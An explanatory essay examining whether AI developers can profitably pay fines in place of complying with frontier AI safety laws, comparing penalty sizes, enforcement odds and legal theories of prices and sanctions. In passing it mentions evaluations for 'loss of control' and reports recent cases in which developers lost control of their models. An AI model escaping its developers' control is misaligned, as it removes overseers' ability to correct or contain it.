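# Should firms be allowed to pay instead of complying with AI safety requirements?

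## What it means to pay instead of complying

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and the European Union has its AI Act. These laws require the companies that train such models to take steps such as assessing a model's dangers, publishing their safety rules and reporting serious incidents. Regulators enforce these duties mostly with fines. A company can compare a fine with the cost of complying, and sometimes it will find that breaking the rule is cheaper. Economists and lawyers have long argued over when the law should accept payment in place of obedience, mostly in cases of pollution, accidents and broken contracts, and the same question now arises for AI.

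Suppose a developer must finish a risk assessment before it releases a new model, and the assessment needs six more weeks. Its managers estimate that waiting will cost $40 million in sales because a competitor is about to launch something similar. The fine for releasing without the assessment is $1 million, the most that California's law allows for a single violation. Even if the managers are certain that the state will find out, releasing now leaves the company $39 million better off. The $40 million is the firm's gain from non-compliance, which means whatever it saves or earns by not meeting a requirement, including the value of releasing a product sooner. The fine is too small to make waiting the more profitable choice, though the managers may still wait because they worry about the company's reputation, think the assessment is worth doing, or believe in obeying the law.

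If a firm releases six weeks early and pays $1 million, one can say that it broke a rule and was punished, or that it bought the six weeks. The payment is the same in both descriptions, and legal theorists disagree about how much they otherwise differ.

### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), an article by the Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter that the magazine *Regulation* summarised in 1985, distinguishes two kinds of payment. A price is money owed for doing something the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids. A road toll is a price and a speeding fine is a sanction, even if the driver pays the same amount for each. Cooter argues that lawyers tend to see law as commands backed by threats, and so miss that officials cannot run an economy efficiently by giving orders. Economists, he argues, tend to see law as a list of official prices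 for harming other people, and have trouble explaining why some misbehaviour should be forbidden even to those willing to pay for it.

Prices and sanctions also affect a firm's decisions differently. Suppose a rule requires thirty days of safety testing. If the state imposes a sanction of $10 million for any shortfall, a developer that tests for thirty days pays nothing, but one that tests for twenty-nine pays the same $10 million as one that does no testing. If the state instead charges a price of $1 million for each missing day, a developer that tests for twenty-nine days pays $1 million, one that tests for twenty pays $10 million, and one that does no testing pays $30 million. Each extra day of testing, up to the thirtieth, reduces the charge by $1 million.

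Cooter predicted that firms facing a sanction, whose costs jump if they fall short of the requirement, respond more to a change in the requirement than to a change in the penalty. A typical sanction is more than enough to deter most firms, so a moderately larger one changes little. But if the state raises the requirement to forty days of testing, most firms will test for forty days. Firms that face a price instead weigh the costs and benefits of each additional day, so even a modest change in the price will alter how much they test.

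All this assumes that the sanction is larger than the firm's gain from breaking the rule. For the developer with the unfinished assessment, the fine would have to be more than forty times larger to exceed that gain. A fine that small works much like a price, and a badly designed one. Because it is flat, a developer that has decided to skip one day of testing has no financial reason to do the other twenty-nine. The amount is also unrelated to the harm that the missing tests might have prevented.

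Cooter advises officials to charge a price if the harm an activity does to other people is easier to determine than the right standard of conduct, and to impose a sanction if the standard is easier to determine. A price is supposed to equal the harm, so officials must measure the harm to set the price well. They do not need to know how much of the activity is right, because firms will work that out once they face the full cost. To set a sanction well, officials must know what conduct is correct, because that is where they draw the line, but they do not need to measure the harm in each case.

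The harm is very hard to measure for frontier AI. If skipping a day of testing raises the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in ten thousand, the right price for that day is $1 million. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the right price is $10 million, and nobody has a record of past accidents that would show which figure is correct. Officials would find it nearly as hard to say exactly which tests a model needs. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends transparency-based laws partly because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Still, some standards are easy to state and check. An official can tell whether a developer has published a safety document, or reported an incident before the deadline, without estimating how much harm a breach would cause. Cooter's argument favours a sanction for duties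 like these. It is much less conclusive about the content of a test, because officials know neither how much harm a breach would cause nor exactly which tests to require.

A statute's wording does not always make clear whether it creates a price or a sanction, and Cooter suggested some ways to tell. A price usually varies with the harm and ignores the payer's state of mind, while a sanction tends to be heavier for someone who acted deliberately and need not vary with the harm. By this measure, strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, is a price, while negligence, under which it pays only if it fell short of reasonable care, is a sanction.

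### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

Cooter's distinction is about the firm and the state, and leaves out the people who would bear the harm and whether anyone needs their permission. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) starts with conflicts between people, such as when one neighbour wants to make noise and another wants silence. The state must decide whose interest prevails and how to protect that interest, which the paper calls an entitlement. The paper describes three ways to protect it.

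Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts, and the holder may refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay a value set by the state, even if the holder would have demanded more. Under inalienability, the holder may not sell even to a willing buyer. The same thing can be protected in all three ways in different circumstances. A neighbour who wants a house must pay a price the owner accepts (a property rule), the government may take it for public use and pay compensation (a liability rule), and the owner cannot sell it while drunk (inalienability).

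The public has an interest in not having an unassessed and possibly dangerous model released. If a property rule protected this interest, the developer would need consent to release the model before it was assessed. It could hardly bargain with millions of people, so an agency would have to act for them and could turn down any offer. If a liability rule protected the interest, the developer could release the model whenever it liked and pay a sum set by a legislature or court. If the interest were inalienable, even the agency could not sell permission to release the model without an assessment.

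The legislators in the opening example presumably did not mean to sell permission to release early. But because the only penalty they set was a small fine, they gave the public only the protection of a liability rule, and no one had worked out how large the payment should be.

Calabresi and Melamed supply part of a serious case for liability rules. They argue that when nobody is sure whether a benefit is worth its cost to society, the cost should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the two. A developer knows more about its model than any official does, and may know that a particular test would reveal nothing new. Letting it pay to skip that test could save money without reducing safety. But this works only if the developer bears the cost of being wrong, and a $1 million payment falls far short of that if the possible harm runs to billions. Letting firms pay also raises an issue of fairness.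 Calabresi and Melamed mention a society that requires everyone to do military service but lets each person buy a way out, and note that such a choice depends partly on how the society wants to distribute wealth. A payment that a small AI company could never afford might be trivial for one of the largest.

### Whether paying ends the duty

Both classifications leave room for argument about particular laws. A simpler test is whether a firm that has paid must still do what the law required. If not, the firm has a payment option, which is a rule or practice under which paying ends the duty to comply.

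A statute may still require a developer to assess its model after paying a fine, but if the agency collects the fine and never asks for the assessment, paying has ended the duty in practice. A legislature can guard against this with a make-good rule, which obliges a violator to meet the original duty even after paying. The rule suits some duties better than others. A developer that missed the deadline for an incident report can still file the report. If it released a model six weeks too early, it can still complete the assessment, but doing so won't protect the people who used the model during those six weeks.

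The US Supreme Court faced this kind of question in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The 2010 Affordable Care Act required most people to have health insurance and charged those without it a payment that the statute called a "penalty". As the Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) explains, five justices thought that Congress's power over commerce did not let it make people buy insurance. The requirement could therefore stand only if the payment was really a tax.

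The Court disregarded the label and looked at how the payment worked. It compared the payment mainly with a supposed tax on employers of children, which it had struck down in 1922. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* lists four features that had made that charge a penalty. It applied to firms that departed from a detailed course of conduct. It took a tenth of a firm's net profits for the year, whether the firm had employed five hundred children all year or one child for a day. It applied only to employers who knew the child was under age. And the Department of Labor, which does not normally collect taxes, could inspect the premises.

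The insurance payment, by contrast, was far less than the price of insurance for many people, so paying it could be a "reasonable financial decision". It did not depend on anyone's state of mind. The tax authorities collected it with the ordinary income tax and could not prosecute those who failed to pay. The Court seems to have given most weight to the fact that people who paid faced no other consequence. Congress expected about four million people to go without insurance and pay, and the Court doubted that Congress thought it was creating four million outlaws. It concluded that people "may lawfully choose to pay in lieu of buying health insurance", and that the payment was therefore a tax.

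The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court declined to decide when a charge becomes too punitive to be a tax, and never discussed whether the health law, like the child labour law, prescribed a detailed course of conduct. In *The Power to Tax, Not to Destroy*, the legal scholar Neil Siegel reads the decision as resting mainly on the payment's effect, which would be to discourage people from going uninsured without preventing them from doing so.

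The case doesn't determine whether state AI laws are valid, since it concerned Congress's taxing power, but its list of features is still useful. A fine under California's AI law is a penalty in form, because the conduct is unlawful and the attorney general, rather than a tax collector, pursues it. Its effect may be closer to that of the insurance payment, because if the fine is much less than the cost of complying, paying it is also a reasonable financial decision, whatever legislators intended.

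### Holmes's bad man

In a well-known argument, Oliver Wendell Holmes reduced legal duties to the consequences of breaking them. He told lawyers in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that to understand the law they should look at it as a "bad man" does, someone who cares only about the material consequences. On this view, a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make people suffer in some way if they do or fail to do certain things. Holmes saw almost no difference, for the bad man, between being fined and being taxed for an act. Likewise, the duty to keep a contract means that you must pay damages if you break it, "and nothing else". If Holmes is right, the developer who releases early and pays $1 million has met its legal obligations in full.

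Holmes conceded that the law sometimes imposes a duty to do more than pay. A court may issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and imprison or otherwise punish the defendant until he obeys. Holmes thought such cases too few to build a theory on, which may have been fair for the private disputes he had in mind. Such orders are much more central to safety regulation, since officials in many industries can halt a product until it meets the standard. In those industries, even Holmes's bad man would predict that he will have to comply.

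The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a deeper objection in *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that the predictive account describes law only as an outsider would see it. People who accept a rule use it to guide their own conduct and to criticise others, and for them a breach is the reason for the punishment as well as a sign that punishment will follow. A judge deciding a case can hardly be predicting their own decision. The law also often treats a forbidden act differently from a taxed one, even when the fine equals the tax. Under Delaware corporate law, for example, directors who knowingly have their company break the law for profit breach their duty to the company, while directors who choose to have it pay a tax do not.

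Holmes's account seems wrong as a description of what a duty is, but it is still a good way to check a draft law, because some firms will sometimes behave like his bad man, who cares only about what the law will do to him, and competition may push others to do the same. Holmes said he was not recommending cynicism. He wanted lawyers to know exactly what the law would do to such a person. Finding out how many managers treat a fine as a price would take experiments, such as the one in which day-care centres began to fine parents who came late.

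### What AI safety laws require

Four kinds of requirement recur in current laws: publishing and following a safety framework, assessing models, reporting incidents, and securing models against theft and tampering. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees signs of consensus on safety frameworks in particular, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

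California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the leading example of a law that requires safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, filling what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a void left by Congress. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework, a document saying how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that a catastrophic risk is one of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

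According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. A company that already has a safety framework gains almost nothing by paying instead of publishing it. Paying instead of following the framework is more tempting, because the company may discover a week before a launch that the framework requires six more weeks of work.

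The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to assess models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. It also requires providers to give the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on an adequate level of protection against cyberattack. California requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it keeps outsiders and its own staff from stealing or altering unreleased models.

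New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider such differences minor but meaningful, and the convergence between the two laws more important. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law.

Officials have begun to use their powers. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over incidents involving its models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes a broader effort to monitor whether AI companies comply with the state's laws.

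### Five ways of paying

There are in principle five ways a firm could pay instead of meeting one of these requirements. Only fines and damages are a normal part of AI law today, but the others have long been used in other fields.

- It can break the rule and pay a fine, which is a sanction in law but becomes a payment option when the authorities take the money and let the breach continue.
- It can pay an exemption fee, a sum set in advance that buys release from the requirement, so that the firm never breaks the law at all.
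- It can buy a tradable permit, a transferable right to a fixed amount of a limited activity, such as emitting a tonne of gas, from another firm that can do with less.
- It can pay for an offset, a reduction of harm or risk somewhere else that takes the place of a reduction of its own.
- It can go ahead and pay damages to the people it harms, or pay an insurer beforehand to cover them.

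## How fines compare with the cost of complying

Some firms that break a rule never pay a fine, so a developer comparing the fine with the cost of complying also has to consider how likely it is that it will have to pay. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard version of this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender much like someone weighing a risky investment.

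Let g be the firm's gain from non-compliance, F the size of the fine and p the chance that the firm will have to pay it. If the firm complies, it forgoes the gain and pays nothing. If it breaks the rule, it keeps g and loses F with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by g − p × F. A firm that looks only at money will therefore comply when

p × F ≥ g

A firm's expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a firm has a one-in-four chance of paying $100 million, its expected fine is $25 million, and that will not stop it from breaking the rules to gain $40 million. The fine would have to be at least $160 million, which is the gain divided by the chance of paying. This assumes that the firm treats a one-in-four chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $25 million, which is roughly right for a large company whose survival is not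 at stake. The calculation also leaves out damage to the firm's reputation.

Becker pointed out that a state can raise the expected fine by increasing either the chance of punishment or the size of the fine, and that the first costs far more. It takes inspectors, auditors and lawyers, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Legislatures rarely set enormous fines that few offenders ever pay, though this would seem to be the cheapest policy. This is partly because judges are reluctant to ruin one firm for something that most others got away with, and partly because no fine can take more than a firm has. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a heavier punishment.

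The right size for a fine depends on its purpose. Becker wanted offenders to bear the harm they cause, so that they would still commit an offence if they gained more from it than everyone else lost. This is close to Cooter's idea of a price, and it implies a fine of roughly the harm divided by the probability of being fined. A legislature that wants every developer to finish its risk assessment needs a fine of at least the developer's gain from not finishing, divided by the same probability. For frontier AI, the gain is probably easier to estimate than the harm, because a developer's managers will often have forecast what a delay would cost them.

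### What the laws charge

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets SB 53's penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can incur the penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework. Only California's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

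New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers cut these ceilings from $10 million and $30 million to bring the act closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same ceilings. The text from the Illinois General Assembly also lets the state fine a developer that fails to commission an independent audit. Neither state lets private citizens sue over a breach.

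The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of their worldwide sales in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

The main proposal in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking the order. Wilful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

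The table includes SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The last column gives the most that a developer with $40 billion in turnover could pay for a single breach lasting two weeks.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | One breach, two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
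| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.2 billion |
| EU AI Act: prohibited uses of AI | In force | 7% of turnover or €35 million | $2.8 billion |
| EU AI Act: misleading national authorities | In force | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | $400 million |
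| US FRONTIER Act: ordinary duties | Pending | $1 million per violation per day | $14 million |
| US FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Pending | $10 million per violation per day | $140 million |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $100 million, if that cost was $1 billion |

SB 1047's penalty would have grown with the cost of training the model. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. The penalty applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer could have skipped a test without being fined if neither occurred. After Newsom vetoed the bill, he convened a working group to design a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's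 *SB 53* (2025). The law that eventually followed capped the penalty at $1 million, regardless of the model's cost.

Some penalties are very small. New York and Illinois fine large developers $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which lists the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. Those fines would take almost three years to reach $1 million. The federal bill would charge $10,000 a day for a similar failure, or $3.65 million a year.

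### A two-week delay

Suppose the developer with $40 billion in turnover must delay a new model by two weeks to finish a required assessment, and the delay would cost it $500 million. A single $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. California would have to find 500 separate violations, each warranting the maximum fine, for its fines to equal the cost of the delay. New York, which fines repeat violations more heavily, would need 168.

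Daily fines are only a slightly stronger deterrent in this case, because the developer would be in violation for just two weeks. At $1 million a day, it would pay $14 million, or 2.8% of what it gained. Daily fines deter more if the developer never finishes the assessment, since they would reach $500 million after 500 days. Even breaking an emergency order for two weeks would cost only $140 million in fines, which may be why the drafters added criminal penalties.

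The EU's ceiling of 3% of annual turnover comes to $1.2 billion, more than twice the $500 million gain. That deters the developer only if its chance of paying the maximum is at least 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 42%. The ceiling equals about eleven days' sales. If a company gains more than that by breaking a rule, no fine under the ceiling can outweigh the gain, even if the company is certain to pay it.

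OpenAI's revenue in 2025, the year that would count for a fine imposed in 2026, was reportedly about $13 billion, so a fine of 3% would be about $390 million. A gain of $500 million from not complying would exceed that fine even if the fine were certain. But a two-week delay to one model would probably have cost OpenAI less than $500 million, which was roughly its entire revenue for an average two weeks that year. If the cost shrank in proportion to turnover, to about $163 million, the chance of having to pay the fine would again need to be 42% to offset the gain from not complying.

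Fines deter a fast-growing developer less, because the gain from not complying depends on what it can sell this year, while the maximum fine depends on last year's turnover. If OpenAI's sales doubled in 2026, the same two weeks would be worth about $325 million, but the maximum fine would still be $390 million. The chance of paying the maximum would then have to be 83% to offset the gain.

Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, and a 5% chance of paying it would outweigh a $500 million gain. The maximum would be that high mostly because of Google's advertising revenue. The same percentage therefore deters a diversified technology company far more than one that sells only AI, even if their models are equally dangerous.

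### The chance of paying

Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement and to keep the fine proportionate. Europe's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover for serious breaches, but when Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, a record at the time, that was only about 1% of the company's turnover. If the Commission typically imposed a quarter of its ceiling, the developer in the example would expect to pay $300 million when caught, and it would profit from breaking the rule even if it were always caught.

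A developer pays a fine only if officials learn of the breach, decide to pursue it, prove it and collect the money, so the chance of paying is the product of the chances of these four steps. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the developer pays 24% of the time. For the chance of paying to reach 42%, each step would have to succeed about 80% of the time.

For AI, the hardest step in enforcement may be learning of the breach. An outsider can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but usually cannot see whether its staff ran the tests it promised. Detection also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI,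 met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about recent cases in which developers lost control of their models came from voluntary disclosures.

Delay and settlement reduce the expected cost of a fine further. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a dollar paid four years from now costs it about 68 cents today. If it also settles for half of the original fine, the cost falls to 34 cents per dollar of that fine. A developer with a 30% chance of facing a $1.2 billion fine would then have an expected cost of about $123 million, less than a quarter of what the two weeks were worth.

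Several proposals would make firms that break the rules more likely to be fined, without changing the fine itself. One is AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in California on 7 December 2026. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers and require companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and says Attorney General Bonta is co-sponsoring it. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

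The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of whether large developers follow their frameworks, and the developers would have to publish the reports with sensitive parts removed. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously and report to the government at least every six months. Some in the industry criticise audits, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version of the bill. The bill's supporters worry instead about whether anyone will be able to act on the reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would run the system.

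### The allegation against OpenAI

SB 53's fines had something close to a first test in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. The framework commits the company to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI must assign the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards that apply.

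OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing tiers for any of them. It had evaluated the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks "critical", the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

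OpenAI denied breaking the law and told *Fortune* it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and the newer document explained how its practices align with particular legal requirements. The Midas Project has a reasonable argument, because the statute penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own framework. But OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and no court has decided how closely a developer must follow the wording of its published framework.

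It is also unclear how many violations there would be. If each model counts as one, the maximum penalty is $3 million. If each missing tier counts as one, there are twelve violations and the maximum is $12 million. Later that month Bonta served OpenAI with the subpoena over incidents involving its models, but as of early December he had not announced a penalty under SB 53.

Even $1 million could be enough to deter this breach. If the assessments already exist, publishing twelve numbers costs almost nothing, so a small fine would exceed the gain from withholding them, provided OpenAI expected to pay it. But $1 million is too little if producing the numbers would have taken weeks of further testing, or if one of them would have required the company to add safeguards before release.

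### Taking back the gain

US environmental law has a more direct way to keep firms from profiting by breaking rules. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settles a case, its policy is to estimate what the polluter gained, recover at least that much, and add an amount for the seriousness of the violation. It uses a computer model called BEN to estimate the gain from postponing or avoiding costs. Suppose a factory installs a $10 million filter two years late and could earn 8% a year on the money in the meantime. The delay is worth about $1.4 million to the factory. If the filter would also have cost $500,000 a year to run, the factory saves roughly another $1 million.

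An AI developer that skips a test also saves on staff and computing power, and officials could estimate those savings in much the same way. But most of the $500 million in the example comes from reaching customers two weeks earlier. To measure that gain, officials would have to work out how many of those customers would have gone to a competitor or waited. The developer's internal forecasts would be the best evidence, but if officials used them to set fines, managers would have a reason to stop writing them down.

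The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that a fine based on the firm's gain can fail to deter if officials underestimate that gain even slightly. If officials estimate a $500 million gain at $480 million and fine the firm that amount, the firm still profits by $20 million and breaks the rule, even if the harm runs to billions. A fine based on the harm would leave a much wider margin for error, but for AI the harm is even harder to estimate than the gain.

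A fine equal to what a firm gains by violating the requirements is not enough to deter violations if some violators escape it. A firm that gains $500 million and has to hand it back half of the time still keeps $250 million on average. To remove that expected profit, the fine must be at least the gain divided by the probability of paying, which here is $1 billion. US federal criminal law allows fines of up to twice the offender's gain, which would be enough if at least half of offenders paid.

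Legislatures have combined fixed ceilings with rules for violations that bring financial gain before. California's *Financial Code section 5310*, as published by Public.Law, sets a ceiling of $1 million, lets it rise by the day to $5 million for a continuing violation, and has a separate rule for violations that bring financial gain. A similar federal banking statute of 1989 allows a penalty as large as the gain. Legislators could add that clause to SB 53, and if they expected many violations to go undetected, they could allow a multiple of the gain.

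### The case against very large fines

One objection to making small fines much larger is that authorities make mistakes. Suppose a developer that follows every rule still has a 5% chance of paying a $1.2 billion fine because an official misreads a vague requirement. Its expected loss is $60 million, and to avoid that it may delay useful products or keep them out of a country. Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because firms that comply can still be fined. If p is the chance that a violator is fined, q the chance that a compliant firm is fined by mistake, F the fine and g the gain from violating, the condition for compliance becomes (p − q) × F ≥ g. With p at 42% and q at 5%, the $1.2 billion fine deters only violations that would gain the firm up to $444 million.

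The best reply is to keep the heaviest fines for duties that are easy to understand and breaches that are easy to prove. Drafters can also protect developers who make honest mistakes. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, exempts an inaccurate statement in a developer's report on a new model if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This approach works less well for duties such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, where officials and developers may sincerely disagree about what the law requires.

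Raising SB 53's maximum fine on its own could also do harm by leading developers to promise less, since the law holds each company to a framework that it writes itself. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company facing a $1 billion fine for every broken promise would have its lawyers remove anything specific, such as a commitment to publish four risk tiers for each model. The FRONTIER Act would limit the problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework, so that developers could not avoid fines by making their frameworks vaguer.

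The objection that larger fines would encourage developers to hide incidents is, if anything, more worrying. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, which depends on developers reporting what goes wrong. Suppose an incident would reveal that a developer had broken its framework. If the developer reports it, there is a 50% chance of a fine for the breach. If it hides the incident, there is a 10% chance of being caught and fined for both the breach and the failure to report. If each fine is $1 million, reporting costs $500,000 on average and hiding costs $200,000, so the developer already has a financial reason to hide the incident. If the fine for the breach rises to $1 billion and the other fine stays the same, reporting costs $500 million on average and hiding costs about $100 million. The expected saving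 from hiding the incident therefore grows from $300,000 to about $400 million. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen similarly argued in 1994 that heavier penalties for corporate crime can discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing among its staff, because whatever it finds may be used against it.

This argument concerns the structure of fines more than their size. In the example, reducing the fine by 80% for developers that report their own breaches would lower the average cost of reporting to $100 million, slightly less than the cost of staying silent. Similarly, if a polluter promptly finds, discloses and corrects a violation, the EPA can waive the part of the penalty that reflects seriousness while still recovering the economic gain. SB 53's penalty clause has no such discount, and its maximum fine for hiding an incident is the same as for any other breach. Protecting employees who report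 their company would also make staying silent riskier. Illinois's law forbids retaliation against them and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

Very large fines could also ruin small companies. The state laws mostly avoid this by fining only large developers, but the FRONTIER Act's main penalty would apply to every company that trains a frontier model, including those too small for its heavier duties. A start-up that left one required report unpublished for a year could owe up to $365 million.

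Tying fines to turnover protects companies with low sales, but it can make their fines too small. A laboratory may spend billions of dollars on training before it sells anything, and a fine of 3% of its turnover would then be zero. The EU's alternative ceiling of €15 million prevents that, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. SB 1047's formula would have suited such a company better because it depended on the size of the training run. AB 1 takes a similar approach to deciding whom to regulate, since its strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, whatever their revenue.

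## Do people and companies treat a fine as permission?

In Becker's calculation, a fine is one more cost to set against the gain from breaking a rule. On that view, a small fine might deter very few people, but it could never make violations more common. In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini introduced a small fine at some Israeli day-care centres, and violations doubled. Lawyers and economists often cite the result as evidence that people treat a fine as permission to break a rule.

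### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract parents signed gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

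Before the fine, the six centres each averaged 8 late arrivals a week. They averaged 16 while the fine was in force and 19 after it ended. The four other centres stayed between 8 and 10 throughout. Each of the six had about 34 children to be collected five days a week, so late pick-ups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten, and most parents still came on time.

Late arrivals fell slightly in the first week of the fine, to an average of 6.5 per centre, then rose to 11, 14 and 17 over the next three weeks. They levelled off between 18 and 19 and stayed there after the fine ended. The average was lower during the fine (16) than afterwards (19) mostly because the 16 includes the early weeks, when parents were still adjusting.

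Six centres is a small sample, and the weekly counts varied widely: one centre recorded 35 late arrivals, then 10, then 24. But lateness rose at all six centres with a fine and fell slightly at three of the four without one, which would be unlikely if the fine had no effect.

The fine was also small. A baby-sitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so a parent who came half an hour late paid about what a baby-sitter would have charged. The fine for parking illegally was 75 shekels, and the fine for driving through a red light was 1,000. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, but that doesn't explain why a small fine led to more lateness than no fine at all.

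### Guilt or information

The fine may have displaced a moral motive. Parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, and felt they should not take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they may have seen her time as a service they could buy, and people don't usually feel guilty about buying more of a service. It did not seem to matter that the notice called the charge a "fine", or that the money went to the centre's owner and the teacher got nothing extra.

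This explanation does not easily account for the last four weeks, when the fine had ended but lateness stayed high. Parents were again paying nothing for teachers to wait, so their earlier reluctance to be late should have returned. Four weeks seems long enough for that, since lateness had taken about that long to double. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people may also follow the norm "Once a commodity, always a commodity", but they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

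Gneezy and Rustichini found some support for this in another experiment, where they paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 IQ test questions. They offered some groups extra money for each correct answer. The group offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than the group offered nothing extra. Mentioning a tiny payment seems to have made people think of the test as a badly paid job.

The other explanation, which doesn't depend on guilt, is that parents took the fine as a sign that the worst the owner would do was charge them 10 shekels. Before the fine, they did not know whether she would do nothing about repeated lateness or expel the child.

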